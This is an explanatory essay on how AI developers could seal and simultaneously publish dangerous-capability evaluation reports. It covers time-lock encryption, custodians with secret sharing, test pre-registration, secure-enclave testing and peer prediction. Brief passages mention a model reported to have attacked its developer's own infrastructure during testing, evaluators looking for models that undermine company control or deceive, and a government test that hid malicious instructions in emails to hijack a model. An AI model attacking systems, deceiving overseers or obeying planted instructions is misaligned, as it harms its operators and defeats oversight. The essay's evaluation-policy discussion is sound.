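Developers could lock their reports with a key that doesn't exist yet, instead of making everyone compute until the release date. A service called drand publishes a new random-looking value at fixed intervals. The League of Entropy, a group that includes companies and universities, has run it since 2019. With tlock, a tool built on drand, anyone can encrypt a file so that one of these future values will open it.

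Each member of the group holds a share of a secret number, s. At each interval, or round, the members use their shares to sign the round's number. More than half of them must take part to make a signature, but they don't have to put s back together. The signature is also the key that decrypts every file encrypted to that round.

The method relies on a pairing, an operation that takes two points on elliptic curves and multiplies the secret numbers attached to them. The developer picks a random number, r, and publishes a point made from it. It then combines r with the group's public key, which contains s, and the point for the chosen round. The developer locks the report with the resulting value, which depends on r × s. On the release date, the members publish a point that combines s with that round, and anyone can pair it with the developer's point to get the same value. If s is 3 and r is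 4, both calculations give the value for 12. Nobody outside the group has the members' point before that date.

This would suit simultaneous disclosure well. The faster of drand's networks starts a round every three seconds, so a developer could seal its report to the round 864,000 ahead and know almost to the second when it would open, 30 days later. A rival couldn't open it sooner by using more computers, and one signature would open every developer's report. No coordinator would have to do a long calculation, but the developers would still have to exchange hashes first to prevent copying.

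The developers would have to trust that no majority of the members would collude, because a majority could produce the signature early without anyone else noticing. That trust is reasonable for a month, since the members have their reputations to protect and many other people use the same service. The developers would also have to trust that enough members would still be operating on the release date. If the network shut down for good, nobody could open the reports.

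The mathematics is now harder to trust. Only the difficulty of finding discrete logarithms on a pairing-friendly curve called BLS12-381 hides the group's secret. The NSA lists pairing-based cryptography among the things to check for, and Valsorda notes that BLS12-381 has a 255-bit group despite the larger number in its name. An attack that works on all groups of about that size would affect the curve, but one that exploits something peculiar to P-256 might not. int08h leaves open whether BLS12-381 is affected.

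The cost of an attack could also depend on what it needs, which int08h suggests might be many signatures from one device or a huge table computed once. drand publishes more than 10 million signatures a year under one key, but these signatures don't use the fresh random numbers that ordinary elliptic-curve signatures need, so an attack that exploited those numbers wouldn't work against them. Computing a huge table might be worthwhile because other systems use the same curve.

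A successful attack on drand would be worse than one on a rival's squaring puzzle, because drand's secret would open every file encrypted to any future round, while factoring the puzzle's number would open only the reports sealed with that number. A developer might not pay millions of dollars to read a report that will be free in a month, but it might already have drand's secret for another reason.

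In 1996, Rivest and colleagues proposed agents who each publish a secret at a set time. This scheme would avoid pairings. An agent can lock a share with ordinary encryption, using its future secret as the key, but the developer has to contact the agent to have this done. Five companies could do that easily, although it would be inconvenient for millions of users.

### A custodian with a publication date

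The simplest arrangement is for developers to give their reports to someone who promises to publish them together. Bank supervisors already publish the results of stress tests this way, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. Banks have as much reason as AI developers to worry about looking worse than their rivals.

The US Federal Reserve uses data from the banks to estimate the losses itself, then publishes every bank's results at once. In 2021 it published the results on June 24 and told banks to wait until after the markets closed on June 28 to announce their plans for dividends and share buybacks.

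The European Banking Authority's stress test is closer to what AI developers would do, because banks calculate their own results. They all use the same economic scenario and rules, and supervisors challenge figures that look too favorable. The authority published results for 64 banks together on August 1, 2025, so no bank could see how the others had done before deciding when to publish.

The European exercise also has banks submit their figures several times, which a disclosure round shouldn't copy. Between submissions, supervisors question the banks, partly by comparing their figures with those of other banks. A bank told that its losses look unusually low learns something about the other banks' losses. If a custodian told a developer that its hacking score looked low, the developer could switch to another test setting to bring its score closer to the others, which is the kind of matching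 the custodian is meant to prevent. To avoid this, the custodian should accept one final report from each developer and comment only after publication.

Banks have also bargained with supervisors over results before publication. The Federal Reserve showed 19 banks their preliminary results before it published its first crisis stress test in May 2009, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it reduced several of the capital shortfalls after the banks objected. Citigroup's shortfall fell from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion. Some of the objections may have been correct, but the public saw only the final figures. If each developer published a hash of its report before the custodian saw it, readers could check whether the report had changed afterwards.

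Supervisors can also order banks to take part, whereas a custodian of AI reports might have only the developers' consent. But to enforce the release date, the custodian only has to hold the files before the deadline and publish them afterwards, even if a developer changes its mind. The developers could sign a contract that forbids withdrawals and lets the custodian publish without further permission.

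A developer would find it hard to pressure a regulator, but the regulator might have its own reasons to delay. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose about the cryptographic weaknesses and when. A government custodian that found something similar in an evaluation report might want to delay the whole round. An independent evaluator such as METR would have more experience with the material, and it has already handled confidential information from four developers for one report. But it depends on developers for access to their models and, like a regulator, could leak the results.

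A custodian that can read the reports can check that each one is complete, and could reject a blank file before the deadline. No time-lock puzzle allows this check. The drawback is that the custodian knows all the results before the public does.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards for the other's tests.

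This case shows that two direct competitors can agree on a date and keep to it without a puzzle or a custodian. It is weaker evidence about sealing. The tests mostly concerned how the models behaved, such as whether they flattered users, made things up or went along with harmful requests, rather than whether they had reached a dangerous-capability threshold. Each company was also reporting on its rival's models, which creates different temptations from reporting on its own. A company that has tested a competitor's model may want to appear fair or hope for gentle treatment in return.

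Neither company published a hash of its findings about the other's models beforehand, and the shared release date doesn't show whether either had read the other's draft before finishing its own. They could have exchanged drafts to correct errors, which would be sensible in a joint exercise but would defeat the purpose of a sealed round.

The delay also meant that both reports described models their developers had already replaced, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 by August 27. Frontier models now come out so often that a 30-day seal could have the same effect, unless developers started the round before releasing the models.

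Large companies have since coordinated on a tighter schedule. Ma reported that on the day of the NSA's advisory, eight of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google and OpenAI, issued a joint statement supporting a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. But they were publishing a single agreed text, and no company had a reason to back out after seeing what the others had written.

### Several custodians for a handful of companies

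Time Capsule solves a harder problem than AI developers face. It is designed for participants who can't agree on anyone to trust and might be strangers on a blockchain. A handful of known companies can sign contracts, meet in person and choose custodians together. If one of them fails to deliver a report, everyone will know which one. Their unusually large computers and skilled mathematicians also make puzzles less reliable for them than for almost anyone else.

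The best choice for such a group is probably to divide each report's key among several custodians. With five custodians and a rule that any three can rebuild the key, a round could work like this:

1. Each developer publishes a hash of its report and a long random string, then encrypts both with a random key.
2. It gives every custodian the encrypted file and one share of the key before the deadline.
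3. The custodians publish a signed list of the hashes and name any developer that missed the deadline.
4. On the release date, the custodians publish their shares, and anyone can open the reports and check them against the hashes.

No mathematical discovery would help a rival that had fewer than three shares. To share the number 7, for instance, a developer can pick a curve such as 7 + 3x + 5x² and calculate its value at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, keeping only the remainders after dividing by 23. The five shares are 15, 10, 15, 7 and 9. Three points determine the curve, so any three custodians can find its value at zero, which is the secret. The first three would calculate 3 × 15 − 3 × 10 + 15 = 30, which leaves 7 when divided by 23. Two custodians would learn nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 22 fits exactly one curve through their points.

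The report itself still needs ordinary encryption. AES, the usual standard, has held up well so far. The attack in Anthropic's July work applied to a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds, and even that attack was far from practical. The developers should also avoid sending the shares over a connection that depends on 256-bit elliptic curves. With only five custodians, somebody could deliver the shares by hand.

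Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of leaking its share. A single custodian holding the reports alone would expose them in 1 round out of 20, whereas three or more of the five would leak in about 1 round out of 860. The same calculation applies to custodians that refuse to publish or lose their shares. It assumes independent failures, which would be wrong if all five answered to the same government or stored their shares with the same cloud company. The developers should therefore choose custodians from different countries and of different kinds, such as two public AI institutes, two evaluators and a university.

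A reluctant developer could still hand out inconsistent shares. Verifiable secret sharing lets the custodians detect this before the deadline by comparing extra data, and some versions don't rely on unproven mathematical assumptions. But it can't show that the encrypted file contains a proper report. Developers that care more about checking the report than about secrecy could let one custodian read the files.

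| Arrangement | What could open the reports early | What could keep them closed |
|---|---|---|
| Time Capsule | More computers than expected | A coordinator that keeps the result |
| Chain of hashes | Faster chips | Nobody does the calculation |
| drand and tlock | Collusion by a majority, or a weakness in the curve | The network shuts down |
| One custodian | A leak or a break-in | The custodian refuses to publish |
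| Five custodians, any three of whom can open | Three leaks | Three refusals or losses |

This arrangement fails if the developers can't agree on custodians. American and Chinese companies might not accept any organization that the other side's government could pressure, and even with a mixed panel, each side would have to consider whether it trusted enough of the members. A time-lock puzzle would then be more attractive, even though its delay is uncertain.

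Each developer could also publish a puzzle as a backup in case the custodians never release their shares. The puzzle would be a chain of hashes that is expected to take 90 days to compute and leads to the same key. The developers would post the puzzles only after the signed list was public. Even a rival with chips 21 times as fast as expected would need more than four days to finish one, and the two-day deadline for handing over reports would have passed by then.

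## What a sealed report does and does not prove about a model

Sealing a dangerous-capability score doesn't make it more accurate. A sealed bid is a promise that the bidder can keep by paying, but a score is a claim about a model, which may be false. A developer could commit to a score of 38%, open its report on the agreed day and pass every cryptographic check without having run the test. Employees or outside testers might expose an invented score, so a developer is more likely to seal a real score that gives the wrong impression.

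### Real scores that mislead

A score can be too low because the testers didn't have enough time to bring out the model's abilities. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

The format of a test can also affect whether it shows a difference between models. OpenAI's report on o3 included a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that the easier version may have been too easy to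 separate the two models. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. Nobody had cheated, but readers could still have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

A developer can also run a test several times and seal only the score it prefers. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the model has an even chance of solving each one, and the developer must strengthen its safeguards if the score is 45% or more. A single run has about a 14% chance of scoring below 45%. If the developer runs the test ten times, it has a 77% chance of getting at least one such score.

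Companies have done something similar to get high scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found one leading AI company tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the best.

Finally, the report may describe a version of the model that nobody will use. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a model's commercial usefulness can conflict with its performance in safety tests. A developer therefore has a motive to have one version tested and sell another. The versions can also differ for innocent reasons. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early checkpoints (copies of a model saved before it is finished), and a model can change after such a test.

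### One numbered slot per developer

A sealed report is poor evidence if the developer may have sealed several and can open whichever compares best with its rivals' reports. Timestamps don't help, because each report could have a genuine one. A disclosure round therefore has to accept only one report per model, and readers need to know which report that is.

Numbered slots would prevent a developer from sealing several reports on the same model and revealing only the one it prefers. Before the round starts, the custodians publish a list assigning each model a slot, such as slot 3 for developer C's newest model. C writes "slot 3" in its report before hashing it, and the custodians accept only one hash for that slot. Readers then ignore any other report from C about that model, even if it has an earlier timestamp.

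A developer with several models would need a slot for each, and the custodians would have to fix the list of models before testing began. Otherwise, the developer could test all its models and submit results for only the least alarming one. Companies under the same owner should count as one developer, or a subsidiary could claim a second slot for the same model.

Slots limit the number of reports but not the number of test runs behind them. In the 100-task example, the developer could still run the test ten times and put its lowest score in its only slot.

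### Registering the test before the run

To rule out that choice, a developer would have to fix the terms of the test before running it. It would write them in a short file:

- the test and the exact set of questions
- the model version and the software tools it may use
- the number of runs and of attempts at each task
- the way of calculating the score
- the pass mark

The developer would publish a timestamped hash of the file, run the test, and later release the file with its report. Readers could then check that the developer set the pass mark before it had the score. If the developer in the example registered a single run, its chance of reporting a score below 45% would fall from 77% to 14%.

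Registering a test in advance works only if the developer hasn't already run it in private. A model's answers depend partly on random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. A developer that had tried ten seeds could register the one that gave the lowest score and then repeat that run officially. Drawing the seed from a public source of randomness, such as drand, after the registration deadline would prevent this. The developer could still run the test beforehand, but it couldn't choose which run counted. Using questions that the developer has never seen would be a stronger defense.

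Registration also doesn't make a test better. A developer could register the easier virology format and follow its plan exactly. If it published the plan instead of its hash, experts could object before the run, but rivals would learn what it was testing.

### A common format for reports

Sealed reports are hard to compare if each developer decides what to include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. Under it, a report should state the number of questions and their format, the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how many times the developer ran the test and how uncertain the score is. It should also state what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, and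 whether the developer registered that in advance. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent party can read them and vouch for them in the report.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard, which didn't exist when the companies wrote them. They could apply 23 of its criteria, seven of which no report met even in part. None gave a sample question, for instance, or stated what would have proved its conclusions wrong. Reporting also varied within a single document, with OpenAI's report on o3 meeting 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

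All three reports included a version of the virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the uncertainty in the score but left out how human experts had done, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports included expert scores but left out the uncertainty. Reed and colleagues compared Google DeepMind's results on six tests with expert scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three and may have matched them on the rest. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Google DeepMind had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but couldn't tell whether it was dangerous.

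A shared template would make such gaps obvious once the reports were opened, but a developer can still describe a bad test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM is for assessing how a test is reported, not whether the test or its conclusions are sound.

### Results with and without safeguards

Two developers can run the same test and report it on the same template but still measure different things. Suppose a model answers 80% of dangerous questions correctly when it has no safeguards, but only 5% with them because it refuses the rest. One developer could report 80% and the other 5%, even if their models were identical.

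Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that readers need both numbers. The score without safeguards estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or tricking it into ignoring its restrictions. The score with safeguards indicates how well the restrictions work. They explain what each combination would mean:

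| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Reliably refuses | Probably safe to release, even as a download |
| No dangerous capability | Often complies | May be safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability | Reliably refuses | May be safe as an online service, but not as a download |
| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

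Bowen and colleagues' survey of the companies' reports found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards. Anthropic had reported scores for Claude 3 and 3.5 only from a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often that version refused. OpenAI's report on o1 gave both kinds of score. If all three companies had sealed those reports and opened them on the same day, readers still couldn't have ranked the models. The rules of a round should therefore require scores both with safeguards and from a low-refusal version.

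### Matching the report to the model on sale

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary ID, so that evaluators can tell which version they tested without learning how it works. A hash of the model's files would be a stricter ID, because changing a single number in the model would change the hash. The developer could put this hash in its sealed report and in the name of the model it sells. The developer would need separate hashes for the filters and instructions around the model, which can affect the answers as much as the model does.

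Customers of an online service never receive the model's files, so they can't compute their hash themselves. A developer could publish one model's hash and serve answers from another. The developer could deposit a copy of the model with a custodian for later checking, but few companies would want to hand over such a valuable asset.

A cryptographic proof could avoid that. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that a particular response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving a response takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as producing it. That is far too much for every response, but an inspector could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one response in 10,000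 would add less than 1% to the total computation.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

A more direct way to prevent false reports is to run the test on a computer that neither the developer nor the evaluator can tamper with. Google DeepMind announced a trial of this approach on August 27, 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to keeping exam questions from a student. The evaluators couldn't see the model's internal numbers, called weights, and Google couldn't see the questions.

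The trial used a secure enclave, a protected environment that even the computer's owner can't look inside. The computer's chip signs a hash of the software it is running, using secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Outsiders can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they expect. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. If the software is trustworthy, the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to conspire to cheat.

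Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in their technical report:

1. The developer or the evaluator starts the enclave. Whoever does so can also switch it off, but has no other special power.
2. Both sides check the signed hash of the software.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, each with the code needed to run them.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. A side can black out the secret parts if the enclave confirms that they use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
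5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, an AI-auditing nonprofit, tested it with questions that the industry group MLCommons had kept in reserve and no model had ever processed. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, whose software managed the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the questions nor the model's answers.

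The technical report gives no score for the model, so its main result is that the procedure worked with assets both sides wanted to protect. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only five public questions and GPT-2, a small public model. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, citing a 2023 figure from Nvidia. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacle.

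The researchers also report several weaknesses. Gemini relied on Google's private code, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to a test in which it couldn't inspect everything. Outsiders couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its public source code, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Because Google owned the model, the cloud and part of the checking process, the test required a lot of trust in the company being tested. The largest models would also need many linked chips, which the researchers haven't tried yet.

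Even with these weaknesses, the method could improve sealed reports. The developer wouldn't see the questions, so it couldn't prepare a model for them or pick the model version that answers them best. The enclave could also sign a record of the model's hash, the questions' hash and every answer, so that the developer couldn't leave out a bad run.

A disclosure round could also have the enclave encrypt the score for the custodians before the developer sees it. The developer would then commit to its result without knowing it. But it would need to learn the score soon after the deadline, in case it has to strengthen its safeguards.

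Running a test in an enclave still doesn't show whether the test was good, or whether the developer will sell the same model it uploaded. Readers could check the second point only by combining the signed record with a method such as FlashProve.

### Evaluators inside the companies

People with enough access can notice problems that no hash would reveal, such as an abandoned test or a team that was told to stop early. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

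The first results show that an outsider can learn a lot that the public may not see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, which they wouldn't know if a developer had left it out of its own report.

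OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot looks much more restrictive.

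Apollo's and Transluce's projects are mainly about how models behave, so neither would confirm a score on a biology or hacking test. But an embedded evaluator could do that fairly easily by comparing the sealed report with the developer's internal records, counting the runs, and signing a statement that the model on sale is the one the developer tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that an evaluator's presence throughout development also matters, because a test of the final version could not have caught problems that arose much earlier, such as the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator that works at several companies could also carry information between them.

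A shared evaluator also makes results easier to compare. For the four-company *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed each company's most capable internal models during the same month, regardless of their release dates.

### Scoring reports against each other

If nobody can inspect a developer's tests, perhaps the sealed reports could be used to check one another. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes an economic method for this called peer prediction, which pays people for honest reviews when nobody can verify them. It treats each review as a prediction of what another reviewer will report, and pays more if the prediction is good.

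Suppose two evaluators test the same model. Beforehand, they think it equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each test gives the right answer 80% of the time. An evaluator whose test indicates danger should expect the other to find danger too with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If her test indicates safety, the figure is 32%. The method attaches those predictions to her two possible reports and pays her 1 minus the square of the error:

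| Her report | Payment if the other reports danger | Payment if the other reports safety |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Safety | 0.54 | 0.90 |

If an evaluator's test indicates danger and the other evaluator is honest, she can expect about 0.78 for telling the truth and 0.65 for lying. Sealing would help here because she could get 0.90 every time if she read the other report first.

The method is much less effective when each developer tests its own model. Say there is a 60% chance that two developers' models are alike, meaning both dangerous or both safe. A developer should then expect its rival to report danger with a probability of 53.6% if it finds its own model dangerous, and 46.4% if it finds its own model safe. The reward for honesty falls from 0.13 to 0.005, a factor of 25. The custodians could multiply the payments by 25, but they would first have to know how alike the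 models were, which is one of the things they want to learn from the reports.

A developer with an unusual model might do better by lying. Suppose its new training method has made its model very good at hacking, and it thinks there is only a 40% chance that its rival will report danger. The prediction attached to "safety", 46.4%, is closer to 40% than the one attached to "danger", so the developer would do better to report safety. The payments would then reward it for matching what it expects its rival to report, much as in the case of the developer that has three defensible scores and seals the middle one.

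The developers could also agree to report safety whatever they find. In the first example, both would then collect 0.90 every time, more than they could expect from honesty. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser showed that honesty is a stable outcome, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, but it isn't the only stable outcome. No plausible payment would matter much to a company that could lose a product launch by reporting danger.

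Peer prediction would suit outside evaluators better, provided they tested the same model in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but each chose its own tests. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". That is a good reason to have several teams, but teams that explore different ideas can disagree without anyone lying. Peer prediction is most useful for opinions that nobody can check. If two teams have access to the same model and the same registered test, one can check the other's score more simply by repeating the test.

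### Is the science ready?

A skeptic could object that this checking makes dangerous-capability evaluation look more precise than it is. McCaslin and colleagues themselves call the field an emerging discipline with many known problems, and NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, has refocused on strengthening the science behind evaluations. If experts can't agree on what a 47% score on a hacking test means in the real world, proving that a developer registered the test and ran it honestly may only lead people to trust the score more than they should. Registration could also lock developers into bad tests. For instance, a strict rule against changes would have discouraged OpenAI from building its second version of ExploitBench.

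A sealed report should separate the result from its interpretation. Somebody can check today whether a model solved 47 of 100 specified tasks in one run, with specified tools and no safeguards, but whether the model is below the High threshold depends on judgments that experts dispute. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) takes a similar approach to outside assessment, proposing that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

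McCaslin and colleagues add that other fields didn't wait for perfect methods. Medicine adopted reporting standards for clinical trials, and social scientists began registering studies in advance, partly because so much existing evidence was unreliable. Seeing exactly how each test was run is more useful when the tests are weak. Developers could still replace a bad test partway through a round if they also reported the original result and marked the new test as a late addition.

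The objection is right about the verdicts, though. A round could require each developer to seal its verdict on whether the model crossed a threshold, along with its scores, but readers should treat that verdict as the developer's opinion. The British government's AI testing body, UK AISI, recommends describing each evaluation separately, including how the testers brought out the model's abilities. A reader could then accept a developer's virology score and still reject its conclusion about biological weapons.

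## Leaks, side agreements and refusals among known companies

Doweck and Eyal prove their guarantees for participants who affect one another only through the protocol. AI developers also share suppliers, hire each other's staff and follow the same news, so some of the proofs' assumptions fit them much better than others.

| Assumption | For AI developers |
|---|---|
| Messages between participants arrive reliably | Realistic, since companies can also phone or send a courier |
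| Participants know each other's signing keys | Realistic, since they can exchange keys in person |
| Participants know how much computing power the others have | Unrealistic, because companies keep some of it secret |
| An attacker picks whom to corrupt before the round begins | Doubtful, because a company may be tempted halfway through |
| At least one participant is honest | Plausible, but it protects only that participant's report |
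| A report stays secret until the puzzle opens it | Doubtful, because many people know the results |

A proof assumes that each participant either follows the rules or breaks them, but a company can follow the rules and still employ somebody who doesn't. Suppose 200 people at a developer and its contractors know a score, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on before the sealing deadline. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%, compared with 2% if only 20 people know.

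### How a rival can learn a result early

Developers rely on the same few outside testers, such as Irregular and METR. A tester wouldn't normally give one client's score to another, but it might mention that a test has become too easy, or suggest more attempts at each task because that helped elsewhere. Either remark would reveal something about a rival's model. Researchers who change jobs can also carry information between companies. California, where many of these companies are based, doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can join a rival within days. She still has a duty of confidentiality, but she also still knows which settings produced high scores. It is hard to know how often any of this happens, because the companies involved have little reason to report it.

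Some proposals would require a tester to share results. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest that one auditor could test several developers' models and notify all of them whenever a model fails. The others would then pause work on similar models. The notice could be a valuable warning, but during a disclosure round it would reveal one developer's result before the rest had sealed theirs. An auditor working for both schemes could hold ordinary notices until the sealing deadline and send only urgent ones earlier.

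A product launch can reveal a result too. If a developer releases a model with the safeguards that its framework requires above a threshold, outsiders can guess that it judged the model to be above that threshold. Once the model is on sale, they can also run the same tests themselves. Developers would therefore need to seal their reports before any model in the round was released. Because their launch schedules differ, the round could instead cover each company's most capable internal model on a fixed date, as METR's four-company report did.

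Even a vague rumor can help a developer match its rival's score. The developer with defensible scores of 38%, 47% and 58% seals 47% when its rival seems equally likely to report 36%, 45% or 60%. If a journalist reports that the rival's model crossed the 50% threshold, the developer seals 58%, 2 points from the rival's 60%. If the journalist reports that the model stayed below 50%, the developer does best with 38%, which is 2 points from 36% and 7 from 45%. The average gap across the three cases falls from about 9 points to less than 4. Reading the rival's whole report would reduce it only to 2.

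A leak after the deadline does much less harm, because nobody can change a sealed report. The best protection is to seal the score soon after the test, while few people know it. A two-day sealing window doesn't help much if the scores have been circulating inside the company for six weeks.

### Agreements that one honest developer can't prevent

The guarantee against frontrunning needs only one honest participant, but it covers only that participant's message. Suppose developer A honestly seals a score of 60%, while B and C have agreed to choose whichever test settings put them below 50%. B and C can't adjust their reports to A's, and A's report opens unaltered. But every hash and signature is valid despite the agreement between B and C, and readers might conclude that A's model is unusually dangerous.

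Sealing makes such an agreement harder to trust. B can promise to report a low score and then seal a score of 58%, hoping for praise as the cautious company, and C won't find out until it is too late to respond.

The opening has the opposite effect. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler pointed out that sealed bids opened in public are ideal for policing a cartel, because all members can see who undercut the agreed price. If B and C expect many more rounds, C can punish B's defection in the next one by publishing embarrassing comparisons or refusing to cooperate elsewhere. Suppose breaking the agreement would gain B $30 million once but cost it $10 million in each later round. B would come out ahead by breaking it if two later rounds remained, but not if five did.

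No cryptographic protocol can detect the agreement made over dinner. But an evaluator working inside B might notice that the company had no technical reason for its choice of settings, or an employee might report the agreement.

### Staying out altogether

A developer that expects a bad comparison can avoid it by never joining. Economists argue that this shouldn't work, provided readers know that the absent companies have results and hold their silence against them. If readers assume that every absent company has the worst possible result, the one with the best result gains by joining. The next-best then has the same reason to join, and so on until only the worst is left.

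Evidence from China suggests that companies can stay silent about safety results for years. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, although the companies may have tested some of those models privately.

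If a round included one release from each of the nine companies, and each release were as likely to have a result by launch as those in the count, there would be about a 9% chance that the round contained any report. The chance is probably higher for a round held now, because the count covers every kind of release and goes back to 2021, when such reports were rare everywhere. Some Chinese companies have also become more open about their strongest models. Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in a state-run newspaper, reports that MiniMax said its M4 model had broken modern cryptographic schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing. DeepSeek has published a policy for managing severe risks. Still, if a round had to wait for every frontier developer to join, it might never start.

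Conditional promises can help if they require less than full participation. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow or pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer could make a similar promise about disclosure with a lower threshold, such as joining if any three of its five main rivals do, so that no single company could block the round.

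The organizers could also test an absent developer's model themselves. The US government's CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had reported no results on whether attackers could hijack the model. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, then checked whether the model carried them out. It picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and type of task. A custodian could commission tests like these, seal the results and open them with everyone else's. Testing is easiest if the model is free to download. If it is available only as an online service, outsiders would usually have to wait until launch and test it with its safeguards on.

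ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes model tests by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, classing nine as medium risk and two as high risk. But most of the results it reports are anonymous, and a disclosure round needs to show which company made each model.

Governments have stronger tools than publicity. A government could require participation by law, or buy AI services only from developers that take part. Either would work best on companies that operate or want customers in its country.

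### Dropping out after a leak

A day before the deadline, a developer that has agreed to join may hear that its main rival's report is much more reassuring than its own. It can then claim a technical fault and withdraw. The custodians would go ahead without it and name it as having withdrawn, but the developer may prefer a day of awkward questions to a permanent record of an unfavorable comparison.

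A deposit would make that choice more expensive. Doweck and Eyal discuss systems in which participants put money on a blockchain and lose it if they misbehave, but object that somebody could bribe the people who run the blockchain. Known companies can use an ordinary escrow account instead. If a developer thinks a bad comparison would cost it $200 million in sales, the deposit would have to be about that much. Even if the account paid no interest, tying up the money for 32 days would cost an honest developer less than $1 million at an annual interest rate of 5%.

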